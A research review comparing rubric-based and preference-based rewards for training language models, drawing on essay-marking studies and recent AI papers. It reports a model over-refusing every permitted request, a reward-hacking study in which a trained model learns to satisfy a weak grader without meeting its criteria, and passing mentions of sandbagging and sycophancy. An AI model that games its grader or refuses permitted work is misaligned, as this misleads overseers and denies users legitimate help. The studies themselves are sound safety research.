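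That last step is the weakest, because a marker who may consider anything can also consider the student's handwriting or reputation. Sadler concedes that fatigue, bias and the influence of the previous essay affect traditional holistic marking, and that nobody can check a holistic grade except against other people's judgments. Sadler also excludes work whose quality the criteria fully define, such as a problem-solving procedure judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how it handles difficult cases.

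Sadler's evidence comes largely from conversations with academics about how they mark. Many had read a brilliant essay that didn't excel on every criterion, and they commonly adjusted the separate marks until the total matched the grade they thought the essay deserved. If Mia's teacher raised her marks for argument and organization to 5, her total would be 16 and she would overtake Tom. The mark sheet would still not mention her last line, so anyone checking it would get a clear but false account of why she won.

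In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 27 publications critical of rubrics and found that, with few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience, and many assumed that teachers use rubrics only for final grades and high-stakes tests. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, most of the remaining criticisms disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students improve their work.

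This is a fair complaint about how critics support their claims, but it doesn't refute Sadler's premises. Some of them are plainly true, since a list of ten criteria can't contain all 50, but it's unclear how often the omissions change a grade. The reply about helping students is also of little use to developers, because a training reward is a grade.

### Do analytic scores track quality?

Researchers have studied validity less than agreement. In *A review of rubric use in higher education*, Reddy and Andrade (2010) found that most studies didn't describe how the rubric was developed or how its quality was checked. In an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), spelling, grammar and other mechanical features influenced markers more than content did, even when the markers had a rubric.

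Different scoring methods have produced similar results when researchers compared them. Schipolowski and Böhme concluded that their analytic and holistic scores measured the same underlying ability. Humphry and Heldsinger had 20 judges each compare about 100 pairs of stories, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.92 with scores from the redesigned rubric. This is strong evidence that the rubric captured most of what the judges valued, although the rubric included an overall mark worth up to 6 of its 42 points.

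A correlation of 0.92 is still compatible with Sadler's exceptions. Predicting one method's scores from the other's gives a typical error of about 0.4 standard deviations, or four points on a test where most pupils score within ten points of the average. Some of that error is random, but an essay like Mia's could lose many points without much effect on the correlation. The figure also comes from stories by young children, so it may not hold for the university work Sadler had in mind.

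Analytic totals seem to track the quality of ordinary school writing about as well as overall judgments do, but there is little evidence that they track it better. They are most likely to fail on unusual work. Sadler suggests testing any set of criteria by looking for outstanding work that doesn't excel on all of them and mediocre work that does. Finding either means that the list is incomplete.

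### Feedback from separate marks

If Mia gets a 1 for spelling and punctuation, she knows to check her apostrophes, which she couldn't learn from an overall mark of 4 out of 5. This feedback is the clearest advantage of analytic scoring over a single mark or a comparison, although a holistic marker can also write comments.

However, the separate marks are less reliable than the total. Sadler observed that markers often agree on a grade while disagreeing about the criteria behind it, and the German figures of 0.46 for a typical criterion and 0.73 for the sum are consistent with this. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?* (2024), an interview study of university thesis examiners, reports that shared criteria don't produce consistent grades because examiners understand them differently. Students may not understand the criteria either. Giving them a rubric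 with little or no training in how to use it typically has a small or partial effect on their learning, or none.

Broader criteria make the feedback more dependable. The holistic raters in the German study also gave separate marks for content, style and correctness, with reliabilities between 0.62 and 0.71. Adding up the yes-or-no verdicts within each area gave similar reliabilities, from 0.60 to 0.67. A teacher can therefore tell a student with some confidence that the content is weak, but should be more careful about saying which of five content criteria it fails.

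In an explicit-criteria reward, the scores on individual criteria are mainly useful to the developer, because the trained model ordinarily learns only from the total. A developer can average each criterion's scores over thousands of responses, which removes most of the random disagreement that makes a single student's marks hard to interpret. Averaging doesn't remove a halo effect, such as a grader marking down the argument whenever the spelling is bad, because the error is the same every time.

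## What a model can learn from criterion scores and from preference labels

Preference labels come without reasons. A little algebra shows what is missing and which further labels would supply it.

### What one label leaves open

Suppose that a rater's opinion of a response really is a weighted sum of criteria, like the reward in the forum example. The gap between responses A and B is then:

$$r(B)-r(A)\;=\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\big[\,s_k(B)-s_k(A)\,\big]$$

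The difference between the total scores of A and B is the sum of each criterion's weight times the difference between its two verdicts. A criterion on which A and B get the same verdict adds nothing to this sum. The rater will probably choose the response with the higher total, so one label is evidence only about whether the sum is positive or negative.

In the forum example, response A refuses and lectures, while response B complies at length. If p stands for the rater's penalty for each fault, choosing B suggests that:

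$$p_{\text{refuse}}+p_{\text{lecture}} \;>\; p_{\text{long}}$$

The penalties in the example (2, 1 and 0.5) satisfy this. So do 2, 0 and 0.5, which describe a rater who doesn't mind lectures, and 0, 1 and 0.5, which describe one who doesn't mind refusals. A developer deciding whether to work on the refusals or the lectures can't tell from this label which of them bothered the rater.

A few more pairs would settle it:

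| Response 1 | Response 2 | What a preference for response 2 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| refuses and lectures | refuses politely | the rater dislikes lectures |
| refuses politely | complies politely | the rater dislikes refusals |
| complies at length | complies briefly | the rater dislikes length |
| refuses politely | complies but lectures | the rater minds refusals more than lectures |

The developer can find out how much more by showing the last pair to many raters. With penalties of 2 and 1, the gap is 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73 percent of raters will choose the response that complies but lectures. The developer can also calculate the gap from the percentage, since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. With 100 raters, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about 0.44.

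### What many labels can recover

Preference datasets contain thousands of pairs of responses that differ from each other in many ways at once, and nobody has to design the pairs one by one. If the differences vary enough across pairs that no criterion's differences can be calculated from those of the other criteria, the labels together determine every criterion's weight. The argument from a single label therefore hardly applies to a large and varied dataset.

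Preference labels can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together. If every refusal in the data comes with a lecture, the labels can show how much raters dislike the combination, but not how much of that dislike is due to the lecture. The developer needs to add some polite refusals without lectures, because more labels of the same kind won't help.

Labels also have the advantage that they can reflect qualities no criterion covers. Suppose two responses both classify the hateful post in one polite sentence, and one adds a kind word about how tiring moderation can be. Both responses get the same verdict on each of the three criteria, so their rubric scores are equal. A rater may still prefer one, and a reward model can learn from that choice.

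Criterion scores don't reveal how much each criterion should count. Suppose a developer guesses that refusals are worse than lectures and weights them −2 and −1. If raters mind lectures more, preference labels can show this, but the rubric will still penalize refusals more heavily.

A developer can also ask raters for their reasons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which example they preferred and which features made it preferable. Their method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than preference labels alone required, in simple visual and language tasks where the reward was a weighted sum of features. So some of the advantage of criteria comes from recording reasons, which preference data could also include.

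The trained model usually receives only the total score, so separate criterion scores can improve the model only if they make that total a better measure of quality. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### Marking errors instead of choosing winners

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison in which the same workers gave both kinds of feedback on short-paragraph answers to factual questions. For one reward, workers marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, sentences with wrong or unverifiable facts, and answers that left out information. Three networks learned to predict these marks, and the reward was a weighted sum of their outputs. For the other reward, workers compared four answers to each question in pairs. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question.

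The network that judged which of two answers was more complete was right 70.9 percent of the time. The network fitted to overall preferences predicted the workers' choices only 57.2 percent of the time, not much better than chance. Workers also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better. Long answers with a mixture of faults seem hard to compare as wholes.

The difference between the trained models was smaller. On 200 test questions, people preferred the model trained on marked errors 61 times and the one trained on preferences 49 times, with 90 ties. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. But the preference-trained model made more irrelevance and repetition errors than it had before this training, so its reward apparently failed to capture a fault that the workers could see.

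The separate categories may not account for all of the improvement. The marked-error reward also came after each clause or sentence, while the preference reward came only at the end of the answer. In another experiment on toxic text, Wu and colleagues varied only this timing, using the same automatic toxicity scorer throughout. Average toxicity was 0.081 with a reward after every sentence and 0.130 with one reward at the end.

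### Checklists against learned reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. A 72-billion-parameter language model looked at responses of varying quality to each instruction and wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail. The same model then scored two new responses on every item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts at each score. Where an item allowed an exact check, such as counting commas, a program's result also counted towards the score. The response with the higher weighted average was labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and a seven-billion-parameter model was trained directly on these pairs.

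The model therefore learned from preference labels, like the models in the comparison groups, rather than from the separate scores. The checklist could help only by producing better labels and selecting more informative pairs.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
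| Skywork, a learned reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, a learned reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| 72-billion grader, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72-billion grader with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure how well responses meet the requirements in an instruction. The other two give an overall win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for style or length.

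The last two rows are the fairest test of the format because they use the same grader with nearly the same instructions. The checklist improved every result by 3 to 8 points. One example suggests why. The grader without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a string of garbled fragments. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

The comparison with learned reward models doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of the grader. Skywork has 27 billion parameters and ArmoRM has eight billion, and other developers trained both on different data. The checklist did better on the three tests of explicit requirements, which are what a checklist contains. Skywork did better on both general tests. It was also better at predicting which response people preferred, with 90 percent correct on difficult chat examples against 81 percent for the checklist.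 The paper's title is therefore broader than its results, which favor checklists for teaching a model to follow detailed instructions and the best learned reward model for overall appeal.

### Rubrics that a grader reads as a whole

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on medical and scientific questions, but its baselines did not include a learned reward model. It compared ways of instructing one grader, GPT-4o mini. In some runs, the grader gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10 without a reference answer or rubric. In others, it was also given a reference answer or a rubric written for that question. The table shows how the trained models scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training.

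| What the grader saw besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 23.9% |
| a reference answer | 31.7% |
| an AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| an AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| a rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Giving the grader the reference answer alone accounts for nearly 8 of the 12 points between the first row and the best result, so much of the gain may come from telling the grader what a correct answer contains. But rubrics written without a reference answer did just as well as the reference. The gain didn't depend on a stronger model writing the rubrics, since those from a seven-billion-parameter model led to a score of 31.9 percent. Writing down what to look for seems to help even when it adds no outside knowledge.

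HealthBench itself uses rubrics for grading, which could favor models trained on rubrics. The best rubric method also beat the unaided grader on a multiple-choice science test, but by only 7 percent in relative terms.

In all the rubric runs in the table, the grader read the whole rubric and then gave one overall score. When Gunjal and colleagues had it check each criterion separately and added up the weighted verdicts, the results were somewhat worse. Their best method therefore uses written criteria but not an explicit-criteria reward, and it does not record which criteria a response met. The weights also made little difference, as removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional changed the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent.

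A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. This complicates Kaplow's cost argument, because the fixed list is cheaper to use, since a grader can reuse it for every question.

### Lawyers judging legal work

Preferences did much better in a study of legal work. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and gave them 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or answering the arguments in a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers under instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

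For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers, one of each level, with a rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. The researchers pooled the results for each task and measured how well they matched the intended order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubric scores averaged 0.150. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

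Lawyers and rubrics differed less on single judgments than on pooled ones. Lawyers preferred the higher-level answer in 66.9 percent of comparisons, and rubrics scored it higher in 54.2 percent of pairs. Pooling widens this gap. If 17 lawyers, about the average for each pair of levels, are each right 67 percent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 93 percent of the time. If each is right 54 percent of the time, the majority is right about 63 percent of the time. A learned reward model also pools many labels, so the wider gap is relevant to training.

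It was unclear from the labels whether the lawyers were rewarding quality or length, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the comparisons. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The share preferring the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

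If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent answer's original advantage over chance. With length balanced, lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57 percent of the time. That estimate is uncertain, and preferring a longer answer isn't always a bias. A longer memo may cover more exceptions, and some of the rewritten answers may really have improved.

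The intended order is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it reflects what the researchers asked the model to do, and the model may not have done it. One experienced attorney reviewed the approach, and GPT-5.4 chose the higher level in 67 to 69 percent of test pairs. The GPT-5.4 checks were pairwise comparisons, which slightly favors the pairwise method.

Legal experts wrote the rubrics for these tasks, and other experts reviewed them. Each rubric had between 2 and 26 criteria. But the rubrics predated the experiment and weren't designed to separate these three levels. Two answers of different levels earned the same points on a criterion about three quarters of the time. A check of five rubrics found that most items measured completeness rather than judgment or nuance. Averaging more scores can't fix this, because the average still reflects only what the rubric measures.

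Comparisons may also have captured expertise that is hard to put into words, as Sadler would expect, but this was probably not the main reason for their advantage. If it were, the most experienced lawyers should have gained most from comparing, yet the advantage was smallest among those with at least 20 years of practice, at 55.7 against 50.6 percent.

The result seriously challenges the assumption that an expert's rubric must be a better signal than an expert's choice. But it applies only to these rubrics and to grading. The researchers didn't train a model on either signal.

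### When splitting a judgment helps

A list helps only if it contains what the verdict depends on. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with AI graders that had to decide whether a reference text fully supported an answer. One version split the answer into separate claims and checked each against the reference. Another split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part. A third made an overall judgment. These are the shares that GPT-4.1 got right:

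| What the grader split | TruthfulQA (false answers) | ASQA (incomplete answers) | QAMPARI (incomplete lists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| nothing | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| the reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |

Splitting the answer worked well for finding false claims but badly for finding omissions, because the resulting list covers only what the answer contains. Splitting the reference solved that problem on ASQA, though the grader read and wrote about 28 percent more text than it did for an overall judgment. A rubric of facts that a medical answer should mention works the same way as splitting the reference.

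Even this ranking depended on what counted as correct. When Zhang relabeled 60 of the answers and accepted nine that were true but incomplete, the order reversed for all three graders that had been tested with every method, though only by a few answers. Splitting the reference enforced completeness, which the new labels didn't require.

The parts must also be easier to judge than the whole, and the grader has to judge them separately. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with people on essays and on instruction following, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 means that both ranked the responses in the same order. When GPT-4o answered all the yes-or-no questions about a response at once, it answered "yes" too readily, and agreement was 0.167. Agreement rose to 0.464 with a separate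 call for each question, but it was higher still, at 0.536, with an overall score.

On an essay task with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of five separate criteria than on the overall mark. Llama 3.1, grading the same essays, agreed with people most on the overall mark. Adding sample essays and context to the criteria usually helped GPT-4o and had mixed effects on Llama. Splitting a rubric into criteria therefore needs to be tested with the particular grader and task. Weak graders may benefit most, since in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics improved agreement with physician-approved answers for graders of every size, but most for the smaller ones.

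Finally, the rule for combining criterion scores has to suit the goal. Yang and colleagues also had eight AI models grade the legal answers, and all did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Penalties caused much of the trouble for GPT-5.4. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones, 10.3 against 9.4, but lost more for errors and irrelevant material, 3.0 against 1.9, so they finished slightly lower. Removing the penalties raised the share of tasks on which excellent answers beat intermediate ones from 37 to 83 percent. Some of the "excellent" answers may not have deserved their label if the penalties were for real errors. Otherwise, a grader can judge many criteria correctly and still produce a reward that favors the worse answer.

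These conditions are easiest to meet when a request states its own requirements, as in "translate this into Spanish and keep it under 50 words". They are hardest to meet for work like a legal strategy memo, where experts may not know what they value until they compare two drafts. Preference labels are the better starting point for such work, provided that the longer draft isn't always the better one.

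## Targeting one behavior with a written criterion

A developer who wants better legal memos has to improve many qualities at once. Other complaints are narrower. The model lectures people, say, or it refuses to classify a hateful post. The precision claim, that a written criterion can correct one such fault without changing anything else, rests on four premises:

1. The developer can write the behavior down as a criterion.
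2. A grader can tell whether a response shows the behavior.
3. Rewarding or penalizing the behavior in training changes how often the model shows it.
4. The model's other behaviors stay as they were.

The first three can hold while the fourth fails, for example if a penalty for lecturing also makes the model curt. The first three are also easier to test, and OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards provided an early test of them in 2024.

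### From a safety policy to a reward

Mu and colleagues began with a sample policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy assigns each kind of request one of three ideal responses. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A person who wants to hurt themselves should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. A request to classify hateful text should get a full answer.

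The researchers broke this policy into 21 yes-or-no propositions, including "refuses" and "judgmental" from the forum example. The request again determines whether a proposition counts for or against a response. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but unwanted in a hard one.

The grader, a language model, may answer only "yes" or "no" about each proposition. The reward uses the probability of a "yes" instead of the answer itself, so a borderline lecture might count as 0.6 of a lecture. A program also multiplies some of these probabilities together to estimate how likely the response is to fall into each of five classes, which range from "ideal" to "disallowed". This gives between 18 and 23 numbers per response, and the total reward is:

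$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) \;=\; R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here p is the prompt, c is the response, each φ is one of the grader's numbers, and each w is the weight on that number. R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on preference labels about helpfulness.

The weights came from generated examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of known quality. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental remark, and one response with the forbidden content. The policy determines which of any two should rank higher, and the fitting procedure minimizes a penalty called the hinge loss, averaged over all such pairs:

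$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss for a pair of responses is zero when the better one scores at least 1 point higher. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet full of slurs, and the helpfulness model scores the leaflet 1.5, a polite refusal 0.5 and a lecturing refusal 0.6. With a penalty of 3 for forbidden content and 1.5 for judgmental language, the totals become −1.5, 0.5 and −0.9. The polite refusal beats the lecturing refusal by 1.4, so that pair has no loss. The lecturing refusal beats the leaflet by only 0.6, so that pair has a loss of 0.4, which raising the penalty for forbidden content to 3.4 would remove. Because there are few weights, a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

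The method used new human labels for only 518 responses. The researchers marked the propositions in each response by hand and used the results to improve the grader's instructions. The method still depended on the much larger set of helpfulness labels used to train R_rm.

### How accurately graders detect a behavior

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the 518 hand-labeled responses. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and training the medium one took about 0.5 percent as much computing power.

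| Grader size | Average accuracy | "States inability to comply" | "Fully complies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| extra small | 43.8% | 5.6% | 37.0% |
| small | 68.1% | 94.4% | 61.8% |
| medium | 74.8% | 29.1% | 64.6% |
| large | 93.6% | 98.3% | 82.9% |

The large grader was right about threatening language 99.6 percent of the time, but even it was wrong about one time in six on whether a response complied fully, which requires judging whether the answer is complete and accurate. The medium grader did far worse than the small one at recognizing a plain refusal, so a good average doesn't guarantee that a grader can apply a particular criterion. These figures may slightly overstate the graders' accuracy, because the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same examples.

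Much smaller graders can now do this kind of work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared graders' verdicts on medical and scientific criteria with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, agreed with the majority on 90 to 91 percent of verdicts, and GPT-5 on about 93 percent. GPT-4o mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62 percent in medicine, where it wrongly passed a criterion in 37 percent of its verdicts and wrongly failed one in 1 percent. The frontier models can be wrong too, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

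Research on grading students supports the same conclusion. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that replacing one human rater with the best language model didn't lower agreement on 91 of 103 criteria for economics and medicine answers. It still recommends checking each task and criterion against human ratings first, since the best setup varied.

A grader must be more accurate than these averages suggest when the fault is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 responses contain a lecture and that a grader is right 94 percent of the time, both on responses with a lecture and on those without. It will catch about 19 of the lectures and wrongly flag about 59 other responses, so three quarters of the penalties will fall on responses without a lecture. Random mistakes mostly add noise to the training, but systematic ones, such as always mistaking frank advice for a lecture, change what the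 model learns.

Asking the same grader again is unlikely to remove systematic mistakes, because a consistent grader will usually repeat them. In tests for *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates rubrics, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed across eight runs on 97.2 percent of criteria.

### Safety and over-refusal under Rule-Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. They trained the first, a helpful-only model, on preference labels that included no unsafe requests. For the second, they added safety labels from raters who knew the policy well and scored four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. For the third, they used the rule-based reward instead of the safety labels. Researchers on the team then judged responses from all three without knowing which model wrote them.

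| Model | Free of disallowed content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| with human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| with rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is a kind of average, 2su/(s+u), where s and u are the two percentages. It weights them equally, and the ranking depends on that choice. The model trained on human safety labels was the safest of the three. Compared with it, the rule-based model had 2.7 percentage points more unsafe responses and 12.3 points fewer over-refusals. Taking both percentages at face value, a developer who considers an unsafe response more than about 4.5 times as bad as an over-refusal should prefer the human labels. In everyday use, permitted requests are far more common than forbidden ones, which favors the rule-based model.

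Its lead over the helpful-only model is 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1, so it could be chance. The clearest safety difference appears on 790 real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier not used in training, rated 85.7 percent of the helpful-only model's responses safe, compared with 95.2 percent for the rule-based model and 98.8 percent for the model trained with human labels.

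Mu and colleagues also ran automatic tests built from the same propositions as the reward, but with new prompts and without the fitted weights. These results deserve less trust than the human evaluation, because a model that benefits from a grader's blind spot in training can benefit from it again in the tests. One result counts against the rule-based reward even though the test used that reward's own criteria. Among medium-sized models, the one trained on human labels gave a hard refusal in the ideal style 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for the rule-based one. This may be partly because the human-label model refused more readily in general.

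Refusal style also provides the best evidence in this work that a criterion can change a behavior:

| Training of the medium-sized model | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|
| imitating ideal responses, no reinforcement learning | 56.2% |
| the same, then the helpfulness reward alone | 0.0% |
| the same, then both rewards | 76.7% |
| both rewards, without ideal responses to imitate | 61.7% |

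The helpfulness reward erased the style that the model had learned by imitation, while the rule-based reward preserved and improved it. But other parts of the reward can outweigh a correct criterion if its weights are too small. When the researchers set the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one, only 2.9 percent of hard refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying these weights by ten raised this to 67.5 percent.

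### Why the first human-label model refused everything

The human-label model in these comparisons was a second attempt. The first got a perfect safety score by refusing too much, including every permitted request in the evaluation set.

Mu and colleagues traced this to the mix of examples. They had asked raters to collect varied responses but hadn't specified how many of the permitted requests should come with a refusal marked as bad. Only about a third did, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The learned reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers, even though safety labels made up 1 percent of its data. They then replaced one response to each permitted request with a refusal drawn from a list of about 50 refusals, and retrained the model.

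A rule-based reward avoids this failure because it penalizes an unwanted refusal whenever the model produces one, even if refusals were rare in earlier data. But the repair shows that preference labels can also target a behavior if the developer supplies pairs that isolate it. In this case, the developer discovered that the pairs were missing only after finishing a training run. The two methods also work together. Adding the rule-based reward to the corrected human-label reward model reduced over-refusals in a medium-sized model by 16 percentage points.

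### Steering with Claude's constitution

Refusing and apologizing are easy to define, but Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on broader behaviors in *From Constitutions to Control*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and the passage it came from. Over several rounds, they split items that mixed two behaviors. For instance, they split an item on political balance into one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and another for right-leaning arguments, because a single balance score can't distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

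Many items, such as the one about holding firm against clever arguments for crossing an absolute limit, rarely come up in ordinary requests. The experiments therefore used 89 active items, chosen mainly because their scores varied enough between responses. The three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each ranked sample responses after reading the whole constitution. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula for rankings converted each model's choices into starting weights.

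To steer a model, Gaebler and colleagues changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring response to each training prompt from a fixed pool, and trained the model to imitate those responses. They shifted political lean by raising the weight for conservative argument and lowering the weight for liberal argument by the same amount. For helpfulness, they raised four weights together, including those for treating the user as an intelligent adult and for engaging with the user's final goals.

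The political experiment used 2,000 questions on 25 topics, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more. As the weights changed, all three models moved steadily from liberal toward conservative answers. The shift was comparable in size to the spread among a set of existing open and closed models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that spread. The shift also appeared on seven topics that the researchers kept out of training, including abortion, guns and religion.

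For the second experiment, the researchers chose prompts from a safety dataset where the more helpful of two responses was also less safe. Raising the helpfulness weights made all three models more helpful and more harmful, including on kinds of harmful request absent from training. Developers can therefore use the weights to choose how much safety to trade for helpfulness, but not to avoid the tradeoff, which was nearly inevitable because the two goals conflicted on every prompt.

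These results support the premise that rewarding a behavior changes it. The change was also measured more reliably than in the automatic tests of Mu and colleagues, because the judge was a separate model that didn't use the rubric. But the training procedure made the task easier. The researchers had filled the pools with varied responses, for example by asking for a strong conservative argument next to a weak progressive one, so a higher weight only had to select responses that already existed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training and can find ways to raise the score that nobody put in a pool. Gaebler and colleagues call this an open question for their method.

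### When rewarding a criterion doesn't produce the behavior

Mahmoud and colleagues did let the model write its own responses during training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific rubrics, once with GPT-4o mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the grader's new passes on individual criteria all three frontier models rejected.

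With the weaker grader, the share of false passes rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The model was increasingly learning to satisfy the grader without satisfying the criterion. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Some false passes would occur without learning, because a verdict that flips by chance also counts as new, but chance alone wouldn't explain the rise.

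In about a third of the false passes, the criterion had two requirements, such as "Recommends stopping the drug and explains why", and the response met only one. Splitting each of these into two criteria would remove this source of error, so these false passes are partly due to the wording as well as the grader.

The kind of criterion also mattered. Criteria asking for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, went from 27.6 to 42.5 percent satisfied, while those requiring the response to be correct or to avoid something went from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The second group carried only 8.6 percent of the total weight, so this result doesn't rule out using criteria to suppress faults like lecturing. In the OpenAI experiments, hand-set weights that were similarly small relative to the rest of the reward also had little effect, and they worked much better when they were ten times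 larger.

A behavior can also be too rare for a reward to reach. Reinforcement learning compares responses that the model actually writes, and if none of them meets a criterion, the criterion can't favor one over another. With eight responses per prompt and a behavior that appears in a fraction q of them, the chance of this is:

$$P(\text{no example}) \;=\; (1-q)^8$$

If the behavior appears in 10 percent of responses, 43 percent of the groups contain no example of it. If it appears in only 1 percent, 92 percent of the groups contain none, so training has very little to reinforce.

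*RISE-RL* (2026) reports failures that fit this pattern. After 300 steps of ordinary rubric training on health questions, five of eight responses still failed a criterion that required a disclaimer and advice to consult a professional. One of eight failed to address the patient's pregnancy history. Giving the model selective guidance during training eliminated both failures. The criteria and the grader were therefore adequate, but the reward alone hadn't taught the model to meet the criteria.

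### Qualities that resist being written down

A grader can't detect some behaviors from a single response. Gaebler and colleagues dropped an item on deliberate underperformance because a weak answer doesn't show whether the model could have done better. For sycophancy, the grader had to compare the response with a new one to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. A developer can still write a criterion for such a behavior, but it has to describe a comparison.

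Essay quality is harder, and Mu and colleagues doubted that their method would extend to it easily. *QUIET* (2026), which proposes a test of creative writing, objects to the weighted sum for the same reason as Sadler, because qualities interact. A surprising ending improves a story that has prepared for it and weakens one that hasn't, so no fixed number of points for surprise is right. A developer could write a criterion for "a surprise that the story has prepared for", but that leaves most of the judgment to the grader. *QUIET* accepts that rubrics have advantages for highly standardized tasks.

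*POLARIS* (2026) trained small models to write long stories using a detailed rubric based on narrative theory, studies of how people judge stories, and features of AI writing. One reason it gives for avoiding a learned reward model is that such a model can go out of date as the stories it scores drift away from the ones it was fitted to. *Writer-R1* (2026) generates rubrics for open-ended writing and uses the share of available points a text earns as the reward.

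The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In the creative-writing tests of *RISE-RL*, ordinary rubric training made a four-billion-parameter model's writing less coherent and weaker in style. The version with selective guidance improved all five measured dimensions of quality and made the model's responses to the same prompt more varied. Rubrics can evidently help with creative writing, but they give a developer far less control over it than Mu and colleagues had over apologies.

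For example, Mia's teacher admired her last line, about wanting her brother back. A developer who wanted more writing like that could add the criterion "ends with a personal reason". A grader could detect it easily and training would make it common, but the model would then end many essays with a missing brother, and the teacher would soon stop admiring the line.

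## Effects on behaviors that were not targeted

The precision claim also requires the model's other behaviors to stay as they were. An off-target effect is a change in a behavior that the developer didn't mean to change. Suppose a developer does add the criterion "ends with a personal reason", and the model learns to close its school essays the way Mia closed hers. Other behaviors could then move in three ways:

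- Correlation: responses that meet the criterion tend to share some other trait, so training rewards that trait too. A language model has no brother, so an essay that ends with a personal reason will often contain an invented relative.
- Spillover: the model shows the new behavior where the developer never rewarded it, for example by ending a lab report with a personal reason.
- Reuse: the developer trains the next model on these essays, and it learns to write about brothers even if nobody rewards that any more.

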